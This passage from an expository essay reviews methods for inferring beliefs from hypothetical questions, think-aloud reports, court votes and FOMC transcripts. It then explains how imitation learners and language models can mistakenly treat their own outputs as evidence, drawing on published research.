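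For example, job-seekers might rate their chances of accepting various jobs. Someone who says 90% for every job differs from someone who says 90% for the well-paid ones and 10% for the rest, even if both exaggerate. The main assumption is that the same unrecorded traits drive the hypothetical answers and the real decisions. People with different traits must also give different patterns of answers, which is another invertibility condition. If both assumptions hold, the analyst can compare real decisions among people who answered alike.

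Some made-up numbers show why this helps. Half of all workers are anxious and half are hardy. Poor health raises the chance of stopping work by 20 points in both groups, from 40% to 60% among the anxious and from 10% to 30% among the hardy. But 60% of anxious workers are in poor health and only 20% of hardy ones. A simple comparison of sick and healthy workers gives a difference of 32.5 points, because the sick are mostly anxious. Comparing workers with the same hypothetical answers gives the correct 20 points.

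Méango and colleagues applied the method to an American survey that asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good or poor, and later recorded what happened. The hypothetical answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual decisions showed a smaller effect, and combining the two sources gave similar estimates to the decisions alone. The gap between what people said and what they did seems to have mattered more here than hidden differences between the healthy and the sick.

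Two hypothetical questions asked before the trial would be enough to tell the three jurors apart. Researchers could reuse the earlier case of a defendant picked at random from ten suspects, asking about it first without the alibi and then with it. The answers would distinguish Ann's high threshold from Ben's low one, and both from Cara's weak response to evidence. This assumes that jurors accept the stated probabilities and would treat real testimony as they treat the imagined alibi.

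The questions might change how jurors think about thresholds. Researchers often separate surveys from real decisions for this reason, so the two sets of data frequently cover different people or can't be linked by name. Méango and colleagues show that unlinked data can narrow the effect of a circumstance such as poor health to a range, but generally not to a single value. Researchers allowed to question jurors anonymously would therefore get only a range, unless the court also let them match each questionnaire to a vote.

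## Think-aloud reports and committee transcripts as evidence of belief

Most records of deliberation don't include announced odds, hypothetical cases or stated probabilities, so the analyst must decide how well what people said reflects what they believed. Someone thinking aloud alone in a laboratory has little reason to mislead, but may be unable to describe their own thinking. Judges and central bankers may have the same difficulty, and they also have colleagues to persuade.

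### What people can report about their own thinking

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against trusting self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often offer a plausible theory of it, much as an onlooker would.

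Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on what people are asked to say and when. Someone who says whatever is on their mind while solving a problem doesn't have to work out why they are thinking it. Ericsson and Simon expected such reports to follow the sequence of thoughts, though speaking might slow the thinking down, and to omit steps that never reach attention. They had much less confidence in explanations and later recollections.

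These positions are largely compatible. A juror who says "the alibi changed my mind" is making a claim about a cause, which Nisbett and Wilson give reason to distrust. To work out the juror's updating rule, it is safer to estimate the alibi's effect by comparing what the juror said about guilt before and after it. A model trained on jurors' explanations may mostly learn how people explain themselves.

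Even an accurate report can leave out the belief, because a person watching the urn may think "two reds in a row" without ever thinking of a number like 84%.

### Whether talking changes the thinking

Thinking aloud would be a poor measurement if it changed how people think. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* that some studies have found that it does, but that a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found no evidence of this. The meta-analysis did find that people performed differently when they were also asked to explain their thoughts, as Ericsson and Simon would have predicted.

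Wurgaft and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They asked 640 people to say their thoughts aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. On the same problems, the talkers solved 49% and the others solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). The talkers also took about seven seconds longer per problem, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

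Talkers and non-talkers found the same problems hard. Their problem-by-problem success rates correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.83 between two random groups of talkers. This is good evidence that talking did not turn the game into a different task, although the same problems could be hard under two different methods. It is weaker evidence about jurors, who may feel committed to an opinion once they have voiced it, whereas saying "five minus three is two" involves no such commitment.

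Many participants said little of use, even though a voice detector prompted them whenever they went quiet. The researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because nothing in them was relevant to the game. They used a language model to turn the rest into graphs of the search for a solution. For example, "five minus three is two" moves a player from the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 12 to the numbers 1, 2 and 12. The best model agreed with human coders less than two humans agreed with each other, but it coded nearly 5,000 recordings in under two hours for $74, which the researchers estimate would have taken a person 816 hours.

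Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division. The graphs, unlike the scores, showed that 47% of those who failed such a problem never tried division. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as a sign that division didn't occur to these players, but some might have considered it and rejected it silently, which would leave the same transcript. Players who set themselves one intermediate goal, such as making 12, succeeded more often than those who set none, but this pattern was weaker or not significant when other language models did the coding.

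### Better predictions from spoken thoughts

Think-aloud reports can also help predict what people will choose. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, studied 72 people who talked through 19 choices between risky options. A language model wrote short programs to predict each person's choices, then tried to improve on the best one. In one condition it received only the person's choices, and in the other it also received what they had said. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices that the language model had not received.

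The spoken thoughts improved predictions for 60% of the participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69% of participants, the best program with speech belonged to a different family from the best one without it. The researchers sorted the programs into three main families. "Explicit comparators" calculate a value for each option and subtract one from the other. "Integrated utility" programs transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option before comparing. "Rule-based operators" apply conditions, such as treating losses differently from gains.

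Xie and colleagues conclude that speech helps to identify mechanisms that choices alone do not reveal, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that speech improves prediction. The ten held-out choices also guided the search, because the language model built on whichever program had predicted them best, and the researchers kept the best of ten searches. This makes the scores in both conditions look better than they would on entirely new choices.

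The change of family is harder to interpret, because two searches using the same choices might also end in different families, and the study doesn't report how often they do. Programs from different families can also make identical predictions. For example, when there are two options, a program that chooses with probabilities proportional to e^value makes the same predictions as one that subtracts one value from the other and applies a logistic curve.

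Programs that describe different psychology can predict the same choices throughout an experiment. Suppose one person judges probabilities correctly but values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much as $25. Another values money in proportion to its amount but squares every probability. Both value a 50% chance of $100 at $25 and an 80% chance at $64. They agree on every gamble with a single prize, so telling them apart requires gambles with two prizes. A think-aloud remark such as "I never win these things" might lead a language model to write the second person's program, but that program would fit single-prize choices no better than the first person's.

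Speech can also improve predictions without revealing a mechanism. "I hate losing money" helps predict someone's next choice whether they subtract values, follow a rule or do something else. A stronger test would use simulated people whose programs the researchers had written, and check whether adding speech led the search to the right family of programs. But the researchers would also have to decide how the simulated people talk, and it is hard to write realistic speech without assuming how thoughts become words.

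### Speech meant to persuade

The methods in earlier sections treat words as a noisy sign of belief. They allow two people with the same belief to speak differently, but they assume that how people report a belief doesn't depend on what they want their listeners to do, which is often false in a committee.

Suppose three committee members each propose an interest rate, and the committee adopts the average. One member thinks 5% is right and expects both colleagues to propose 4%. She proposes 7%, because the average of 4, 4 and 7 is 5. If she expected them to propose 5%, she would propose 5% too. Her view of the economy is the same in both cases, but her proposals differ by two percentage points. Averaging her proposals over more meetings will not remove the exaggeration, because she exaggerates in the same direction whenever she faces the same colleagues.

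A model trained on the minutes could predict both proposals correctly. To recover her belief, an analyst would also need to know what she wanted, what she expected of the others and how the committee combines proposals. Her colleagues face the same problem. If they know she exaggerates, they will discount what she says, and she may exaggerate more to make up for it.

### Three judges and an unrecorded conversation

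Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2018), in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, analyse strategic discussion that nobody recorded. In the US courts of appeals, three judges decide by majority whether to uphold or overturn a trial court's decision. The researchers used votes from about 3,200 criminal cases between 1925 and 1996, together with facts about the cases and the judges. Their model has three main ingredients:

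- ρ, the probability all three judges initially give to the trial court having made an error
- q, the chance that a judge's private impression of the case is correct
- π, the judge's threshold, or how probable an error must be before the judge wants to overturn

The judges share their impressions before voting, and each uses Bayes' rule. Since nobody knows who said what to whom, Iaryczower and colleagues imagine a mediator. Each judge privately tells the mediator their impression, and the mediator recommends a vote to each. The researchers keep only arrangements in which every judge is willing to tell the mediator the truth and follow the recommendation. This device covers the outcomes of every way the judges might have talked, including ways in which they mislead each other. Then

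probability of a set of votes = Σ p(impressions) × μ(votes given impressions)

where the sum runs over the eight possible combinations of impressions, and μ is the mediator's table of recommendations.

The eight possible vote patterns provide seven independent numbers, but the table μ alone has 64 entries. Requiring that judges be willing to cooperate rules out many tables but leaves many others, which imply different values of q and π. The data therefore only partially identify the judges' preferences and the quality of their information.

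Some combinations of accuracy and threshold can still be ruled out. Suppose the judges start at even odds and their impressions are right 60% of the time. Even if all three suspect an error, its probability is only 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77%. A judge with a threshold of 80% would never knowingly vote to overturn, so a court that sometimes overturns unanimously can't consist of such judges. If their impressions are right 90% of the time, three suspicions raise the probability to 99.9%, and judges with a threshold of 80% could all vote to overturn. In the researchers' estimates, poorly informed judges must have similar, moderate thresholds to explain the votes, while well-informed judges may have thresholds that differ widely, so frequent unanimity is not evidence that judges want the same things.

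Votes may reveal little about the discussion behind them, as one court that fits the votes shows. Each judge's impression is 90% accurate, the starting odds are even, and the probabilities of error above which the judges prefer to overturn are 25%, 60% and 60%. Although every judge is a perfect Bayesian, nearly all the information they bring is lost in the discussion. The court overturns about 26% of decisions whatever the judges' impressions, even when all three suspect an error, and it is wrong about half the time. The judge with the 25% threshold sometimes votes to uphold despite suspecting an error, though her impression alone would put the probability of error at 90%. When the mediator recommends upholding, she reasons that her vote matters only if the others are split, and that in such cases there is a 92% chance that both of them had the opposite impression. This lowers the probability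 of error to 17%, below her threshold.

The researchers tested whether deliberation helps by comparing modeled courts that fit the recorded votes with the same judges voting without talking. Deliberation can reduce mistakes when the judges' thresholds are far apart or their information is poor. It tends to increase mistakes when the judges are like-minded and well informed. Such judges would have done well voting separately, and discussion makes bad outcomes like the one above possible.

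The size of these effects depends on ρ, which the researchers vary rather than estimate. With ρ = 0.2, close to the share of decisions the courts overturned, deliberation can be better than silence if the court is divided enough. With ρ = 0.5, disagreement only makes deliberation less harmful. Part of that harm follows from arithmetic. If half of all decisions contain errors and the court overturns 26%, it must wrongly uphold at least 24%. The hypothetical silent court doesn't have to match the observed votes, so it can avoid those mistakes.

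Identification here rests mainly on the assumptions about rational judges, and partly on the near-random assignment of judges to cases. The researchers found that judges' votes varied with the characteristics of the colleagues they happened to sit with, which suggests that judges respond to what others know and do not simply vote their own ideology. But the researchers assumed that judges update by Bayes' rule, so the votes can't be used to estimate the updating rule. A transcript would help narrow down how the judges talked, but an analyst would still need a theory of why they said what they said.

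### How central bankers think policy works

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has much richer records. It meets about eight times a year, many members stay for years, and the Federal Reserve publishes near-verbatim transcripts after about five years. Members see the same staff forecasts, so the record includes much of the evidence they considered.

Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, read the records of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. They coded each participant's preferred interest rate, their stated reasons, and whether they thought policy mainly affected prices or output. The last item is a belief about the slope of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and slack in the economy. Cutting interest rates mostly raises prices if the curve is steep, and mostly raises output and employment if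 the curve is flat.

Howes and colleagues examined why "hawks" favour higher interest rates than "doves". They estimated how each group's preferred rate responded to the staff forecasts and found almost no difference. For inflation, the response was 1.69 for hawks and 1.60 for doves, which counts against the explanation that hawks dislike inflation more. The groups did differ in how they thought policy worked, as doves tended to believe that it had more effect on output, and hawks that it had more effect on prices. Participants who emphasised the effect on output were also more likely to use output to justify their preferred rate.

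The common forecasts in this study help somewhat in telling whether committee members disagree about the economy or about how much inflation matters. But they do not record what each participant privately expected, and individual forecasts don't exist for these years. Howes and colleagues point to later data in which hawks and doves had similar short-run forecasts, and assume that the same was true before.

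The measure of belief also comes from the same speeches as the justifications. Someone who wants lower rates for other reasons has reason to argue that lower rates will create jobs without raising prices. Even careful coding of the argument won't show whether it came before or after the preference.

The transcripts contain apparent changes of belief. In December 1968, Darryl Francis, president of the St. Louis Fed, cited a staff study in which slower money growth would cut inflation from 4% to 2.5% and lower real growth by only half a point. By February 1970 he was citing new research from his bank, in which faster money growth would raise output significantly with almost no effect on inflation. The research may have changed his mind about how policy works. He may also have thought the economy had changed, since participants generally thought policy acted more on output when unemployment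 was high. Or he may have wanted a different policy and cited whichever study supported it.

Votes would be a much worse guide to belief than speech. On average, about 18% of participants preferred a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the committee's decision, but few voted against it. Preferring a rate a full percentage point away raised the chance of a dissenting vote by only about six percentage points. Members who dissented had less influence at later meetings, which gave members good reason to vote with the committee even when they disagreed.

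What people say also depends on who they expect to hear or read it. The study stops at 1990 because Chairman Alan Greenspan's decision in 1993 to publish the transcripts changed how members talked, and they voiced dissent and controversial views less often. Until then, participants had no reason to expect that outsiders would read their words. A model trained on transcripts from both periods could treat a change in what people were willing to say as a change in what they believed.

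### Checking words against forecasts

Individual forecasts, available for later years, provide a second measurement. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *Policy by Committee*, used a language model to extract members' arguments from the transcripts of meetings between 1976 and 2019. The model classified statements about the Phillips curve as implying a steep, moderate or flat slope. It similarly classified beliefs about how strongly interest rates affect output and how strongly credit conditions affect the economy.

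The language model's labels correlated at 0.80 to 0.83 with those of human coders, about as well as two humans agreed with each other. But human coders can also misjudge what a speaker believes. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues show in *Inference for regression with variables generated from unstructured data* that coding errors can bias later results when scores estimated from text are treated as ordinary data. Laarits and colleagues used the human labels to correct for such errors and reached the same main conclusions.

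The more important test compares what members said at earlier meetings with the numerical forecasts they submitted later. Someone who believes in a steep Phillips curve should forecast higher inflation than colleagues when the labour market is tight, and lower inflation when it is slack. In a made-up example, three members all think 5% unemployment is normal. The first two expect 2% inflation at that unemployment rate. The third agrees with the second about the slope but always forecasts inflation 0.3 points higher.

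| Unemployment | Steep curve | Flat curve | Flat curve, always adds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 6% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

At 4% unemployment, the first and third members both look like hawks. At 6%, the first has the lowest forecast of all and the third still has the highest. To look for this reversal, Laarits and colleagues estimated

forecast = meeting average + β₁ × belief in a steep curve + β₂ × tightness + β₃ × belief × tightness

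A habit of forecasting high inflation would affect β₁, while a difference in slopes should make β₃ positive. The estimate of β₃ was 0.20, with every variable measured in standard deviations. The corresponding estimates for the other two beliefs also had the predicted signs. Within the same meeting, the relation between stated beliefs and forecasts reversed as conditions changed.

This is some of the best evidence that committee speech reflects how members think the economy works. The inference depends on the forecasts and the changing state of the economy, because a list of arguments alone would also fit a lifelong hawk with a favourite theory. Members could still be speaking strategically. Laarits and colleagues acknowledge that members might misreport their forecasts, but treat the forecasts as beliefs for simplicity. An advocate could pass the test without believing a theory by basing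 every forecast on it, but would then have to forecast unusually low inflation whenever the labour market was slack.

Preferences can also enter the forecasts because each member assumes that the Fed will follow the policy that member considers appropriate. A member worried about inflation may assume higher interest rates and therefore forecast less inflation. The researchers expect this to make the differences between members look smaller than they are.

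The study is more informative about how members differ than about how each one updates. It measures a member's belief by averaging everything they said on the subject at earlier meetings, which obscures changes of mind. The differences persisted, as members who initially saw the steepest Phillips curve still tended to see a steeper one than their colleagues did four years later. Since 82% of arguments cited public information, private evidence is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

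A committee's decisions can change even if no member's beliefs do. Laarits and colleagues found that decisions moved towards the views of members whose recent forecasts had been more accurate. Suppose the committee gives equal weight to the steep-curve and flat-curve members at 4% unemployment, so its combined forecast is 2.3%. Inflation turns out to be 2.5%, and the committee raises the steep-curve member's weight to 70%. Its forecast for the same conditions rises to 2.38%, although neither member's beliefs have changed. An analyst who sees only the committee's decisions could mistake this shift in influence for a change in belief.

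### Learning from colleagues or giving way to them

Members may also change each other's minds. Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran (2025), in *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, measured the policy stance, emotion and collaboration that FOMC members expressed in the transcripts. They used a statistical model in which members respond to one another, and report that members learn from each other between rounds of a meeting and influence each other from one meeting to the next. Emotional tone had little effect on policy stances but strongly predicted dissent.

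The order of the discussion helps considerably to separate a speaker's influence from opinions that others already held. But the measured stance is only what a member said. A member who moves towards a colleague's position may have found the argument convincing, or may have seen which way the vote was going and decided that resisting would do them harm. Howes and colleagues found that dissenters lost influence, which makes the second explanation plausible. Collecting private forecasts before and after the discussion would help to distinguish learning from giving way.

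Members also use these meetings to negotiate what the committee will announce, so some of their words are not primarily evidence of belief. *Bargaining over Words?* (Ahn, Cook and Doh, 2025) studies how members interact over the language of the committee's public statements. A member may accept "inflation remains elevated" in exchange for a different phrase elsewhere.

### Transcripts inside a model of the economy

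Transcripts can be useful even when the analyst does not try to infer anyone's beliefs from them. *Structural Estimation with Unstructured Data* (Casella, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, 2026) adds measures of FOMC discussion to a model of the US economy. In the model, households and firms plan ahead, many prices and wages change only occasionally, and the central bank sets the interest rate by a rule based on the rate's past value, inflation and output growth. Economists call the actual rate's departures from this rule monetary policy shocks.

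An analyst can't separate the committee's rule from the shocks using the interest rate alone. Suppose inflation rises by one point and the committee raises its rate by half a point. The rule may account for the whole increase, or for only 0.3 points, with the other 0.2 coming from a judgement specific to that meeting. If such judgements often coincide with high inflation, the analyst can easily overestimate how strongly the rate responds to inflation under the rule.

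Casella and colleagues used the share of discussion devoted to each of 40 topics as extra evidence about the shocks. The topics came from a statistical model that groups words which tend to occur together. For each quarter from 1987 to 2019, they assumed

topic measures = constant + effect of last quarter's measures + Λ × shocks + noise

The matrix Λ links the topics to six shocks, including the monetary policy shock. The estimation can set any entry of Λ to exactly zero, so talk about charts or procedure need not count as evidence about any shock. The topics that were informative about monetary policy shocks concerned unconventional policy, inflation, risk and policy credibility.

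Adding the transcripts to the model lowered the estimate of the central bank's response to inflation and raised the estimate of its response to economic activity. Prices also appeared to change less often, and firms appeared less likely to adjust them automatically for past inflation, which together implied a flatter Phillips curve on which past inflation mattered less. The model also predicted the main economic series better overall. Adding the staff's numerical forecasts instead did not improve its predictions overall, so the transcripts seem to contain information missing from those forecasts.

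As in the eye-tracking study, the extra measurement helps only under an assumption about its noise. Anything other than the shocks that moves the topics must not also affect the economy or the errors in the economic data. A banking scare would violate this assumption if it filled the meeting with talk of risk, made households spend less, and was not among the model's six shocks. Casella and colleagues reply, correctly, that such a disturbance belongs in the model, but the analyst can include it only if they know about it.

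The rest of the identification comes from the theory of how households, firms and the central bank behave. Casella and colleagues say that their method eases a practical problem of estimation but doesn't resolve fundamental identification failures. They recover the shocks and a rule for the whole committee, not any individual's updating rule. The topic measures couldn't support much more than that because they ignore word order, so "Inflation will rise and unemployment will fall" counts the same as "unemployment will rise and inflation will fall".

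## When the imitator treats its own words as evidence

The transcripts so far have all come from people, but a trained imitator can also write new ones. This creates a problem even if the imitator predicts human transcripts perfectly. The words "it is A" usually reflect something the speaker saw, whether or not it is on the record, but they reflect only a random draw when an imitator samples them.

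Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be A or B. Several experts look into it privately and announce an answer, and each is right 90% of the time. The transcripts contain only the announcements. An imitator that has seen no evidence gives A a probability of 50%, so it writes "it is A" half the time. If it then reads those words as it would read an expert's, its probability of A becomes

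0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

The imitator's probability of A has risen from 50% to 90% without any new evidence. It will write "it is A" again for the next expert 82% of the time, and a second "A" raises its probability to 98.8%, even though A is still true only half the time.

The text of these sessions is flawless. Real experts also agree with each other 82% of the time, so the imitator is correct to treat its own words as evidence if the aim is to invent realistic sessions. The error matters when someone relies on the answer in the real world, for example by betting on it.

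### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors self-delusions and trace them to a missing distinction. Let θ be what the expert knew and the imitator doesn't, a the statement or action, and o whatever the world sends back. Someone reading an expert's transcript should condition on the action in the ordinary way:

P(θ given a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a given θ) × P(o given θ, a)

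If the imitator chose a without knowing θ, the action is an intervention, which they write as do(a). The middle factor then drops out:

P(θ given do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o given θ, a)

In the example, the middle factor contains the 0.9 and the 0.1. Without that factor, the imitator stays at 50%, though it can still learn from the effects of its words, such as an informed colleague's reply. It is also equally likely to say "A" or "B" next, which fits its uncertainty but makes it sound unlike the experts.

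Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-armed bandit. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 1 at random and wins nothing.

| | Probability that arm 1 is best | Probability for each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
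| After a losing pull, conditioning | 33% | 17% |
| After a losing pull, intervening | 8% | 23% |

The conditioning imitator becomes more confident in an arm after pulling it and losing. It treats its own pull as an expert's, which multiplies the odds of that arm against any other by six, while the loss only divides them by three. In two of the three 20-round runs that Ortega and colleagues show for this imitator, it mostly pulled a wrong arm. The intervening imitator tried more arms early on and favoured the best one by the end of all three of its runs.

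Choosing the right formula requires knowing whether saying something makes it true. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the meeting ends, so a model speaking as the chair should treat those words as evidence that the meeting is over. Saying "Inflation will rise" does not make inflation rise.

Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, requires an expert to be available during training. The imitator predicts what the expert will say, then samples its own statement, which stays in the transcript. An expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have said at that point, and training scores the prediction against that answer. Over many sessions, the imitator's own "it is A" is unrelated to the expert's answers, so the imitator learns to give it no weight.

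Old transcripts can't replace the expert, because if the imitator says "A" where the recorded expert said "B", the rest of the recording no longer follows from what came before. Switching to a recording that begins with "A" doesn't help, because the expert in that recording may have had different evidence. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

### When recordings are enough

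Even unlimited recordings can't solve the problem in general. Suppose each expert repeatedly opens the same one of two boxes and always finds a prize. Either only one of the expert's boxes ever holds prizes and the expert knows which, or both do and the expert has a favourite. The recordings are the same in both cases. If an imitator opens box 1 at random and finds a prize, it should stay with box 1 in the first case. In the second case, the prize is no evidence of the expert's favourite, so there is still a 50% chance that the expert would open box 2.

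*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) proves that, under strong assumptions, the recordings do identify the correct policy, which treats past actions as interventions. The expert's hidden knowledge must stay fixed within each demonstration. There must be infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long and recurrent, meaning that every combination of situation and action comes up infinitely often. The box recordings are not recurrent because no expert ever tries the other box.

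With such data, the analyst can work out from each demonstration how its environment responds to every action and how its expert behaves. The imitator then acts, and weights each demonstration by how well that demonstration's environment predicts the responses the imitator has received, ignoring how likely the expert was to take the same actions. Averaging the experts' behaviour with these weights gives the correct policy.

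Deliberation is far from recurrent. A jury hears the evidence once and votes, and it can't go back to the opening statement to see how the discussion would have gone if someone had argued the other side.

Vuorio and colleagues also developed a practical method that doesn't require unlimited recordings but does require access to the environment. The imitator explores, and a second model learns to infer the hidden facts from how the environment responds. Because the imitator doesn't know those facts, its actions carry no extra information about them. The second model then infers the hidden facts behind the expert's recordings, and the imitator learns what experts do given those facts. On three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft whose engine controls might be swapped, this method clearly beat plain copying, and on two of them it matched a method that could question the expert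 during training.

### Practising against copying

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) compares learners that only copy recordings with on-policy learners, which also train on sequences containing their own actions. On-policy learning requires either an expert who can be questioned or a real or simulated environment to act in.

Swamy and colleagues used the five-armed bandit, varying how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is false. After 2,000 rounds, the practising learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The copying learner matched the expert in some settings and failed badly in others, with a sharp boundary that Swamy and colleagues call a phase transition. Where it failed, the copying learner could pick an arm at random and repeat it indefinitely, so it was right only one time in five.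 A more powerful network or more recordings would not have helped it, because both learners calculated probabilities exactly. Their calculations differed only in whether they included the factor for the expert's choice.

A short calculation explains the boundary. Take the expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time, and a copier that is nearly sure of a wrong arm. It pulls that arm 60% of the time and the right one 10%, so in an average round its own pulls add

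(0.6 − 0.1) × ln 6 = 0.90

to the log-odds of the wrong arm against the right one. If the feedback is false with probability e, then it subtracts on average

0.7 × (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e)

which is 0.38 when e is 25% and 1.23 when e is 10%. The copier therefore tends to stay stuck in the first case and escapes in the second. The tipping point is at about 14%, and a small change in the quality of the feedback near that point decides whether the copier ever recovers.

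Copying is safer when the expert errs more often, because each pull is then weaker evidence of what the expert knew. By the same logic, copying is most dangerous when the speakers are most reliable. On simulated running tasks, a copier given the last five steps of history performed worse on average, apparently because it used the history to repeat itself. The learner that practised showed no such sharp decline.

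A language model could practise deliberating by talking with people who have seen the evidence, but it can't practise on a finished trial because nobody knows how the other jurors would have answered a remark that no one made.

### Influences the expert didn't see

In these models the expert sees everything relevant that the imitator doesn't. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, add influences hidden from both. Their example is an airline whose pricing experts know about seasonal demand, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also move the actual prices, but the experts don't know these costs when they set the profit margin. In their model

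recorded action = expert's intended action + noise

and the noise also affects the situation in which the expert acts. A plain copier therefore learns a false connection between situations and intentions.

If the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier, the history up to that earlier point can serve as an instrument, a variable that predicts the present situation but is unrelated to the present noise. The analyst then seeks the policy whose errors average zero given that earlier history. The method assumes that the noise is added to the action and that there is an upper limit on how long the noise stays correlated. In simulations it outperformed its rivals, but it got worse as the noise stayed correlated for longer, because older history predicts the present less well.

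Even when the method works, it recovers only the best guess at the expert's action given the history, and Shao and colleagues note that the expert's hidden variables remain unidentifiable. The method removes the effect of the noise, but its best guess still uses past actions as signs of what the expert knew, so an imitator acting on its own could still wrongly treat its own actions as evidence of that knowledge. Applying the method to transcripts would also be difficult, since noise doesn't add to a sentence the way it adds to a price.

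### When the delusion does little harm

Later observations often soon outweigh the imitator's error. Suppose that after it says "it is A", a source that is right 99% of the time reports B. An imitator that counted its own words as evidence then gives A a probability of 8%, and one that ignored them gives it 1%. After a second such report, both probabilities are below 0.1%, and the two imitate the next expert almost identically. Ortega et al. and Vuorio et al. both expect little harm when observations are much stronger evidence about the hidden facts than the expert's actions are.

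An imitator may not need the hidden facts. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider drone footage of drivers that doesn't show the tail lights of the car in front. In their numerical example, the driver always responds correctly to the light and scores 1, while an imitator that accelerates exactly as often as the driver at every recorded speed and position scores 0.5. But if the light influenced the driver without affecting which action was best, the same copying would match the driver's performance. Zhang and colleagues give a complete test, based on a causal diagram, for whether imitation can succeed whatever the exact probabilities are. They also show that imitation can match an expert's performance even when the effect of the imitator's actions is not identified.

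Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an imitator has recovered anyone's beliefs. The easiest cases may be the least informative, because when the evidence soon becomes overwhelming, people who underreact to evidence and people who overreact to it end up saying the same thing.

### Fitting the beliefs explicitly

Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, take a different approach with INTERPOLE, a method that puts beliefs into the imitator from the start. They applied it to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, where at each six-monthly visit the doctor either ordered a brain scan or didn't. The method assumes that the doctor holds probabilities for three states (normal, mildly impaired and demented) and updates them by

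new belief in s′ ∝ Σ (belief in s) × T(s′ given s, a) × O(z given a, s′)

where the sum runs over the previous states s, a is the doctor's action and z is the result that follows. T describes how the doctor thinks patients change, and O how the doctor reads test results. Both may be wrong. Each action also has a typical belief attached to it, and the doctor is most likely to choose the action whose typical belief is closest to their own.

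This update contains no factor for how likely the doctor was to choose the action. Ordering a scan is therefore not evidence of dementia, though the scan's result may be, so INTERPOLE avoids self-delusion by construction. It can do this because it assumes the record contains all the doctor's evidence. If doctors also noticed that a patient seemed confused in the waiting room, their orders would carry information the model leaves out, and it might attribute the resulting scans to doctors interpreting the test results strangely.

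INTERPOLE predicted the doctors' orders about as well as a neural network trained only to copy them. Its reconstruction of the doctors' beliefs also suggested that 6.5% of patients had a late scan, after which their doctors jumped to near-certainty of decline. Nobody recorded what the doctors believed, so the researchers could not check this reconstruction. They say the method describes how someone effectively behaves, and they do not claim that it finds the person's real intentions.

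A simulation did allow a check. The simulated doctor overrated how much a negative test result shows and tended to declare a patient healthy after two of them. INTERPOLE correctly found that the doctor wanted to be about 90% sure before doing so. A method that began by estimating the test's real accuracy explained the same behaviour with a threshold of about 70%. As with the jurors who reached the same verdict at different thresholds, we can't tell from this decision alone which explanation is right.

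The assumed structure helps to separate them. INTERPOLE assumes that the doctor reads a given result the same way at every visit, and that the chance of each action depends on distances between probabilities. Relabelling a belief of 90% as 70% would therefore generally change the predicted choices at other beliefs. If the decision rule could take any shape, it could be adjusted to keep those choices the same, as with the urn speakers. The researchers and the medical literature also supply the names of the states. The simulated doctor updated as INTERPOLE assumes, so the check shows that the method can find a biased belief when its assumed structure is right, but nobody can guarantee that the structure is right for a juror.

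### Language models trained on their own attempts

After next-word training, companies now use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. If the model's early guesses are unrelated to the truth and the reward depends on the truth, the model should learn not to rely on those guesses. Recent experiments suggest that this works only partly.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters. Versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba had trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the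 training may have made the models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, since their thinking at each turn did not refer to those answers. Ordinary models did better when the history was removed, so the result doesn't establish that Qwen3 had learned how reliable its own words were.

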